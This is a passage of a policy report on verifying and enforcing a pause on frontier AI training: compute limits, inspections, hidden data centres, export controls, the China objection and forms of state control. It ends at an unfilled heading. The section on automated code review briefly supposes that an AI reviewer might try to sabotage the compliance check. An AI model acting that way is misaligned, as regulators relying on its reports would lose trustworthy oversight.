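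These patterns are clearest in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because most of its computation can be inference. An inspector could correctly report that a cluster was mostly running inference and miss that it was training a model.

A better test for reinforcement learning is whether the weights change. A model that only serves customers can keep the same weights for months, whereas a model in training needs new ones repeatedly. If chips could prove which weights they were running, inspectors could compare those weights with a list of approved models. Scher considers such a list but points out that today's proprietary hardware and software make the proof difficult. The closest precedent is copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

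#### Limits built into chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) collects proposals for controls inside the hardware. A chip could stop after a set number of operations, need a fresh licence from the regulator to continue, or connect only to a small fixed group of other chips, which would let it serve customers but not join a huge training run. The paper acknowledges that not all of these mechanisms are ready to use, particularly those that require modified hardware. Companies already own millions of chips without such controls, so a pause ordered in the next year or two could not rely on them.

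#### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could also repeat part of the company's declared work. The company would keep a log of what each chip did, with hashes of the weights and data. Inspectors would pick short segments at random, run them again on a machine they trust and compare the results. If a fraction f of the log is false and they rerun k segments, their chance of picking at least one false segment is

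1 − (1 − f)^k

A company secretly training on 5 per cent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors who reran 60 segments in that time would have a 95 per cent chance of picking a false one. If the company used only 1 per cent of the cluster, inspectors would need to rerun about 300 segments for the same chance, but the secret run would take more than nine months.

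The calculation is encouraging because 300 short reruns would be very little work for a site of that size. But it holds only if the log covers every chip and a rerun always exposes a false entry. Large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order, so rerunning even a correctly logged computation may give a slightly different result, and inspectors would have to decide how much difference to accept. They would also need access to the company's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets.

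#### Resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar auditors for organisations that are likely to do banned AI research. A resident inspector at a data centre could ask why a job was running, notice new equipment and get to know the staff. Resident inspectors depend less on new technology than any of the other methods. The main difficulty would be finding enough people who understand frontier training well enough to recognise a misleading answer and will work for a government salary.

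#### Switching chips off

Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, the owner could cut the power or physically disconnect the chips and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Inspectors would then have no workloads to interpret, but customers would lose the service. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour each, 100,000 idle H100s would cost about $180 million a month in lost computing time. A government could reduce the cost by switching off only the clusters that a company uses mainly for training and leaving the rest running under closer watch.

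#### How ready the methods are

Two studies of international verification find that much of the technology is not ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six largely independent approaches: one uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against an opponent. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) also find that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but they are more hopeful about the near future because inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology.

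A government that ordered a pause now would therefore depend on people, records and meters. These would probably be enough to show within weeks that a known site had stopped its largest pretraining runs. Smaller amounts of reinforcement learning, run alongside legitimate inference, would be much harder to rule out, and a regulator who needed to be sure there was none would have to switch chips off.

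### Why a long pause also means checking research

Even perfect checks on chips would only enforce a limit on computation, and better algorithms steadily weaken that limit. A long pause would therefore probably need the research restrictions that Barnett describes. Research is much harder to watch than training. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

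Two facts make this difficult task easier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Few people can advance the frontier, probably tens of thousands, although estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted.

Most people would also obey a ban. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people believing that the government will enforce the law. If it is even roughly right, inspectors could slow progress a great deal without catching every rule-breaker. The slowdown might still be smaller than the fall in effort, since researchers at rival companies now duplicate much of one another's work, and AI agents could do some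 of the work of those who left.

#### Whistleblowers, interviews and warrants

Scher lists 28 possible measures for checking a research ban, some of which he thinks may prove undesirable. Eight of them address secret projects, and he ranks whistleblowers first among these. Governments can model a reporting channel on existing ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

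Whistleblowing works best when many people know the secret. If each of 100 employees had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting a banned project, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. With ten employees, it would be 18 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence one another. The automation of research worries Scher because a project that needs only a handful of people and a large number of AI agents has few potential informants.

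Interviews are also ready to use, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to question staff. Lie detectors would add little, since they have not been shown to be reliable for screening. Search warrants can produce better evidence, because researchers usually write down their ideas and results. But officials generally need grounds for suspicion before a judge will approve a search, so warrants are most useful after a whistleblower or an intelligence agency has supplied a lead. For an international ban, Scher suggests warrants from a judge the host country has accepted. The chemical weapons treaty allows short-notice inspections of any site, which the host country cannot refuse, though no country has ever asked for one.

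#### Reviewing code and experiments

Another 12 measures concern organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Scher's first choice among these is automated code review, in which an AI system reads a laboratory's code and experiment records and reports only possible violations. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs. Automated review could cover far more code than human inspectors could read. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the laboratory had submitted everything and that the AI was competent, hard to fool and not trying to sabotage the check. The law would also need a workable definition of banned research, which an AI reviewer cannot supply, and a vague definition would make the reviewer's mistakes harder to challenge.

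One of the five measures that apply to declared chips is to screen requests to models and block help with banned research. Companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, so adding a category would be fairly easy, but proving to an outsider that the screening covered all inference would be much harder.

A more promising idea is for inspectors to check the code of permitted training runs for new methods. Someone might discover a better algorithm on a few unmonitored chips, but they would want a large cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors allowed only known methods on large clusters, the discovery would be much less useful. This check applies when research is most visible, and it requires far less surveillance of individual researchers.

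Scher's last three measures are meant to stop dangerous models, data and algorithms from spreading. They could delay a secret project, but he acknowledges that they are not verification in the usual sense. One proposal would cap computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data to keep the model poor at AI research. Testers cannot currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so they could not be confident that the cap had worked.

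### What inspection costs

Customers would bear much of the loss of privacy. To tell whether someone is using a chatbot for banned research, a classifier has to process that person's conversations, including those about illness or legal trouble. Scher would have software do the first check and pass only suspicious cases to a human. That reduces the intrusion, but people would still have to trust the software and whoever sets its rules. Staff at AI laboratories might have to accept monitoring software on their work computers or, in the strictest version, work in secure rooms without their phones. Monitoring AI agents raises fewer privacy objections, which is one advantage if agents take over more of the research.

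Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system for watching risky research jobs adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring. A regulator looking only for banned research could probably use a system that needs less computing power, but would have to apply it much more widely.

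Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. An inspector who has seen one laboratory's training code could be valuable to another, and a central store of everyone's code would be an obvious target for spies. Inspectors could reduce the risk by doing reruns on the company's premises, on sealed machines that report only whether the results match. Companies may also fear the government. A federal court found in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and an official who wanted to retaliate could do more damage with access to a company's records. Scher warns that rulers could misuse some of these measures for political repression, and Baker and colleagues call for safeguards against abuse.

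University researchers would lose some freedom even if they had no interest in building frontier models. They might have to register their plans and submit papers for review before publication. American universities already review experiments on human subjects, but the process is slow. Those reviewers judge the risk to participants, whereas reviewers of AI research would have to predict what someone else might build with the result, which is far harder. A cautious reviewer would tend to refuse, because the public might hear about a dangerous paper that was approved but would never hear about a useful one that was blocked. Deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would help, as would limiting review to methods for training general-purpose models.

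Switching chips off is the most expensive way to check a training ban, but also the least intrusive. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has no power without reading customers' messages or the company's code. For a pause of a few weeks, a government might reasonably accept the cost at the largest training clusters. A longer pause would make it harder to justify keeping the machines off. It would also bring in restrictions on research, which inspectors can check only by reading people's work or asking them about it.

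## Hidden data centres and training abroad

Inspectors can meter, seal or switch off only the chips they know about. A developer could evade a training ban by using a data centre that the regulator has never heard of, or one in a country where the ban does not apply. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but officials can easily overlook smaller clusters.

### Finding undeclared chips

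Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control the chips of anyone who has enough to break an agreement. Inspectors therefore have to prevent banned training at the sites they monitor, make sure that newly made chips go only to those sites, and find existing chips that are somewhere else. The eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare concentrate on monitored sites and pay less attention to new chips and hidden ones.

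As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, so inspectors have to worry about smaller and smaller sites. They can still monitor a known site of any size by checking each chip and, as a last resort, cutting the power. Covering smaller sites takes more work, though, because there are more owners to check.

Tracking new chips also remains feasible, because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a few plants, and nobody could secretly build a replacement plant today.

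Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They use counts from Epoch AI, which estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a very rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though nothing suggests the missing chips are all in one place.

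Knowing who owns the chips is not enough for an inspector to locate them. The data centres that Epoch AI has catalogued hold about 3 million chips, only 15 per cent of the total. The figure is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images. A government that could demand sales records would find many more of the chips.

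Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. The main clue is large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres, the size needed for such a site. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 nothing distinctive is visible. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because many more places use similar amounts of power. There are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary American businesses also use that much power.

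The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study did not test any sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the true detection limit could be well under 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than are publicly known. But their estimate is also for sites that nobody is trying to hide. They could not rule out that a determined state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

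The analysis covers only what is technically possible. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, consumer graphics cards, the response to a violation, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### What a hidden site could train

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, 10^26 in about 290 days and 10^27 in nearly eight years.

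For a regulator, it is more useful to turn the calculation round. The smallest cluster that could finish a run of C operations during a pause of T seconds has

C / (4 × 10^14 × T)

chips. The results for the limits in published proposals are roughly as follows.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in six months | Chips needed to reach it in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 40 |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 400 |
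| 10^26 | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 40,000 |

Officials who relied on satellites could enforce a limit of 10^27 for two years. They could enforce 10^26 for six months but probably not for two years, and they could not enforce 10^25, the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill, for even six months. The limits that are easiest to enforce by satellite would barely restrain today's developers.

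This is less alarming because an illegal training run would not necessarily produce a frontier model. Training Mythos 5 probably took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which a site with 10,000 chips would need ten years to perform. If better algorithms made training three times as efficient, the same site could match Mythos 5 in a little under three and a half years. If they made it 60 times as efficient, the site could do so in about two months. A gap in detection that is tolerable at the start of a pause could therefore become serious later.

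A national regulator also has sources of information that a foreign satellite operator lacks. It can order chip sellers to name their customers and electricity companies to hand over their records, and it can protect and reward employees who report a secret site. The leading American developers are few and well known, and a site with 1,600 H100s would contain chips worth tens of millions of dollars. A company could hide a frontier training run inside the United States, but it would probably find it easier to move abroad.

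### Moving the work to another country

American courts presume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless the text clearly indicates otherwise. A training ban that did not mention foreign data centres might therefore let an American company keep training in a rented data centre in Norway or Malaysia. Congress could prevent this by applying the ban to American companies and their subsidiaries wherever they train. It could also cover American staff. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted what Americans could do for advanced chip factories in China, and within days some companies told their American employees to stop work.

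A pause is harder to enforce against a foreign company with foreign staff, and officials may not know that the company is training a model. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Norwegian data centre belonging to Nscale, a British company. The chips are equivalent to about 4,500 H100s and could perform 10^25 FLOP in about nine weeks. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the customer was a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for its American stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. A regulator could know about such a site, its owner and its power supply without knowing who was using it.

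US export controls had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips elsewhere. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026).

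Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Since 19 November, anyone who supplies advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips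 on.

The rule would not stop an American company from training abroad, and in those five countries it exempts many shipments to companies with American headquarters from the new requirement. But it provides a model for a pause that applies abroad. Its condition still applies to the chips after their first sale, so a data centre that later starts serving a Chinese customer can also need a licence. If Congress authorised it, the department could attach a similar condition against using chips for banned training runs. Nearly all frontier chips depend on American technology, so the condition would cover most of the world's supply.

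The same rule formally removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. This made it easier for a company expecting a pause to send its weights to a foreign data centre in advance, though the department could still stop it with a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

### Smuggled chips

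Some people evade export rules. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, that is roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If they were all used together, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days. They are presumably spread among many owners, but a tiny fraction would be enough for a training run above most proposed limits.

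The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers, shows how slowly enforcement can move. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the government's account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed's sites the following month. Shilov's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026) reports that the department did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to a foreign organisation, until November 2026. Trump suggested that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. A regulator enforcing a six-month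 pause could not wait two years for diplomatic conditions to favour action against its main foreign suspect.

The controls seem to have made chips scarcer. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by early November, and that Nvidia was imposing a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. Higher prices limit how many chips a secret project can afford, although a government that wanted such a project badly enough would pay them.

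Smuggling also makes small sites harder for inspectors to find. Barnett points out that officials can find these sites only through financial and supply-chain records, where smuggled chips may leave no trace. He recommends that new chips should have to prove their location in order to work. He also recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large data centres, which inspectors can find.

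That advice conflicts with the November rule. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia uses a site where American officials can ask questions. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training at home and moving inference overseas. The rule may slow them down, but it could also make their training harder to monitor.

### Training across many sites

Compute limits are easiest to enforce when a large training run has to take place in one large building. Ordinary training usually does, because the chips exchange terabytes of model updates every few seconds, and few connections between cities could carry that much data.

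Engineers have found ways to train a model across groups of chips that communicate less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models with a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips works on its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. This cut the traffic between groups by a factor of about 500. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish improvements. If such methods worked well enough for frontier models, ten sites with 1,000 chips each could do the work of one site with 10,000, and each of the ten would be too small for satellites to identify reliably.

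Companies already have ordinary reasons to connect distant sites. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are outgrowing the power and cooling available at a single data centre, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to link data centres across regions. These sites are enormous and easy to find, but a regulator has to add up the computation across all of them. The November export rule does this by counting "linked data centres" together.

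Many small sites are harder to deal with. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of clusters that inspectors do not monitor. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, which have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. A checkpoint of a trillion-weight model takes up about 14 terabytes, so the model would not fit in the usual way, however good the connection to the next site. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data transfers, though Barnett thinks a competent opponent might defeat this. Lowering the permitted cluster size would help too, but inspectors would then have to search many more homes, offices and universities.

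### The objection that a pause hands China the lead

The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. An American ban would not stop Chinese developers from training better ones. Opponents of a national pause conclude that it would mainly change who reaches the most dangerous capabilities first.

*The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article from the Free Beacon, calls a pause "unilateral disarmament". It argues that a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers little hope, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty took effect. It also argues that American promises to defend allies did more than the treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The article adds that Chinese hackers have already used a downloadable model to attack Taiwanese government websites, and that no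 sensible leader would give up better cyber defences in the meantime.

The nuclear record is better than this suggests. Of the four countries, only North Korea joined the treaty and then left. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is also far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in total by 1975. But the comparison still does little to support a national pause, because it suggests that restraint depends on which countries join, and China has not agreed to anything similar.

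The longer the pause, the more of its lead the United States would lose. If Chinese developers were six months behind and kept up their present pace, they would draw level after a six-month pause and be well ahead after two years. They might slow down, however, because they learn partly by copying American models and have fewer advanced chips. For both reasons, a short pause would give up less of the lead than the objection implies. A one-sided pause of two years would be much riskier. Lifland's proposal, in which the United States pauses first, negotiates, and resumes slowly if China refuses, at least limits the potential loss.

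Some critics doubt that China is racing in the way Washington imagines. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. It argues that American accounts may misrepresent China's priorities, and that talk of a race has undermined international cooperation. The argument is a good reason to distrust predictions that China will rush to build superintelligence. But it does not fully answer the objection, because a Chinese company could overtake a paused American one simply by continuing its normal work.

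Many people in China see the calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, quotes Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong, who dismissed Amodei's September essay as an attempt "to hang on to a vanishing market lead". China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI while the United States continues to withhold advanced chips.

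### Mutual verification and military sites

Barnett's answer to the China objection is an agreement that both sides can check. He argues that governments will accept lasting restraint only if they are confident that their rivals are also complying. A country therefore has to control its own chips honestly and also convince a suspicious rival that no large stock remains hidden on its territory.

Military sites make hidden training especially hard to rule out. A government may have many AI chips in sensitive military data centres and refuse to let foreign inspectors in. It may also have a classified research programme. A government that has neither may still be unable to prove it. States that expect a ban could stockpile chips beforehand. If two countries exempted their military sites from a ban, each would have to assume that the other was training there. An American law that stopped companies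 but exempted the Pentagon would give China the same reason for doubt.

Barnett's main precedent is the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear forces despite distrusting each other. The comparison is useful because the inspectors went to military bases. Under New START, the last of these treaties, they could confirm the number of warheads on a missile while covers hid the design, much as an AI inspector might count chips without learning what they had computed. Chips are harder to control than missiles, though, because the same cluster could be used to forecast the weather or train a model. The first treaty took nine years to negotiate, and New START expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

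Barnett thinks that world leaders would probably reject such inspections today but might accept them if they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe. Until then, satellite images, power supply studies and chip sales records could provide some reassurance about sites closed to inspectors. He also thinks violators would have to expect consequences, including military force in extreme cases. But an attack on a data centre could start a war, so the threat might not be credible, and a mistaken accusation would be extremely dangerous.

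Barnett argues more broadly that governments are losing the option to restrain AI, whether or not they ever want to use it. A country that refuses inspections can later accept them, but collecting chips that have spread to thousands of owners would be far harder, and he considers it almost impossible to reverse the discovery of a better algorithm or the release of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors therefore have to worry about sites far too small to find from the air.

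Barnett argues for acting early because nobody knows when it would be too late, but the same uncertainty could mean that governments have longer than he fears. Still, most of what he recommends now is fairly cheap, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them and exchanging information with China about large data centres. These measures would be useful even to a government that never ordered a pause, so the argument for preparing is stronger than the argument for an immediate national ban.

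Some supporters of a slowdown would begin with an agreement between the two leading powers, the United States and China. A July report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop more powerful AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call the science of verification "nascent". Singer thinks China's opposition may soften if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

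### Where international talks stand

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, though not about a pause. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The American rule on remote access to chips took effect the same day.

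Four days later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal is not binding, and such a framework need not limit training.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, commits its signatories to little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States or China, where nearly all the leading developers are based.

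## Forms of nationalisation and state control

If a ban did make frontier training a government project, the work would not necessarily become secret. Governments owned both Britain's nationalised coal mines and the wartime atomic bomb plants. The plants were secret, but any newspaper could report on the mines. Who owns a project, who directs it and who may know about it can each change without the others.

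Ownership of an AI company covers its shares, its model weights and sometimes its chips, while control is the power to decide what to train, whom to serve and when to stop. Most public argument about nationalisation is about ownership, but a government that can direct a company and classify its work may have little reason to buy it.

### Six forms, with examples

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of a classified military project. The army owned the plants and kept their purpose secret, but private companies ran many of them. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee.

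A civilian public agency is also part of the state, but it can publish what it does. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights and openly documented training data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed it.

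In a public-private partnership, governments and companies share the costs and the decisions. Belfield's preferred model is the F-35 programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets for the United States and its allies. Allies that contribute more money receive more of the technology, more chances to bid for work and earlier access to the aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

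A government stake in a company does not necessarily give the state control. The United States took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries no ordinary claim on profits but lets the president veto certain decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the Trump administration has used its position in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

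Soft nationalisation does not require the government to own shares. In April 2025 the British Parliament passed, in one day, a law that let ministers give orders to British Steel, whose Chinese owner was preparing to shut the company's last blast furnaces. The owner kept its shares, but the government decided to keep the furnaces running.

A licensed private monopoly keeps its shareholders and managers, while the state restricts competition and usually regulates prices. AT&T ran most of the American telephone network under this arrangement for much of the twentieth century. A training ban that exempted one approved company would create a similar monopoly, even if it were not legally designated as one.

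| Form | Example | Owner | Who directs the work | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified military project | Manhattan Project | State | Army, with contractors | Very high |
| Civilian public agency | Apertus | State | Public researchers | Low |
| Public-private partnership | F-35 | Mixed | Governments and contractors | High for the technology |
| Government stake | Intel | Mixed | Mostly the company | Commercial |
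| Soft nationalisation | British Steel | Private | Ministers, on chosen matters | Low |
| Licensed private monopoly | AT&T | Private | The company, within state rules | Commercial |

Companies can move between these forms, sometimes quickly. In July 1918 Congress let President Wilson take control of the telephone system. The Post Office ran it for a year with AT&T's managers still in place, then handed it back.

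### Where the United States stands

The leading American AI companies remain private, and the government's most prominent arrangement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Six company leaders signed it on 29 September 2026: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.

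Under the accord described in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), each company should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to manage those controls, an external auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the team. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the document also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules.

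Each company has since agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is self-regulation with official encouragement, and it gives the government no share, vote or veto. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps a hostile president, but the accord itself sets no penalty.

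Those dates came from a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

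The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, and Michael is building a system for companies to report break-ins and other incidents. Its leaders told companies they would not tolerate late reports, but the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force is a coordinating body so far, but it could become the body through which the government directs AI companies. Two of its four leaders come from the intelligence and defence agencies, which are used to working in secret.

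Other parts of the government have closer ties to the companies. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an article in the foreign-policy journal The Cairo Review, describes a June executive order that lets developers voluntarily give officials access to a model 30 days before release, so the government can test it under classified conditions. The article calls this "state access without formal state control". It also reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, uses Anthropic's Mythos in its cyber work and has Anthropic engineers on its premises.

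The Cairo Review predicts that any further escalation would come in stages. The government would first require information, then make some training or releases conditional on its permission, and then build its own classified versions and claim priority on chips and power. It would consider seizure only if these measures failed or there was a crisis. The United States currently shows elements of several stages. Mandatory reporting is still patchy, but work with the intelligence agencies is well advanced. The export order that took Fable 5 offline in June briefly made access conditional on permission, without any settled procedure.

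#### Stakes, and a clause in the Senate

Trump has rejected full nationalisation but not part-ownership. When TIME asked him on 28 September why the government did not take shares in AI companies as it had in Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sam Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to give 5 per cent stakes to American sovereign funds, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders has argued for 50 per cent.

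A 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $70 billion at the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation the company was reportedly seeking in September. The stake would give taxpayers a share of any profits but would not let an official stop a training run. A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel could give an official that power for almost no money.

The US Congress has come closest to addressing nationalisation in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a pending bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization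 or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

Under the clause, the Energy Department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The clause does not authorise nationalisation, and Congress would need to pass another law to act on the plan. The Cairo Review, which found the same phrase in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, treats it as an early sign of contingency planning. That seems right, though the bill would also put the weights of every leading model within reach of one department, which would make a later takeover much easier.

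### How China steers its AI companies

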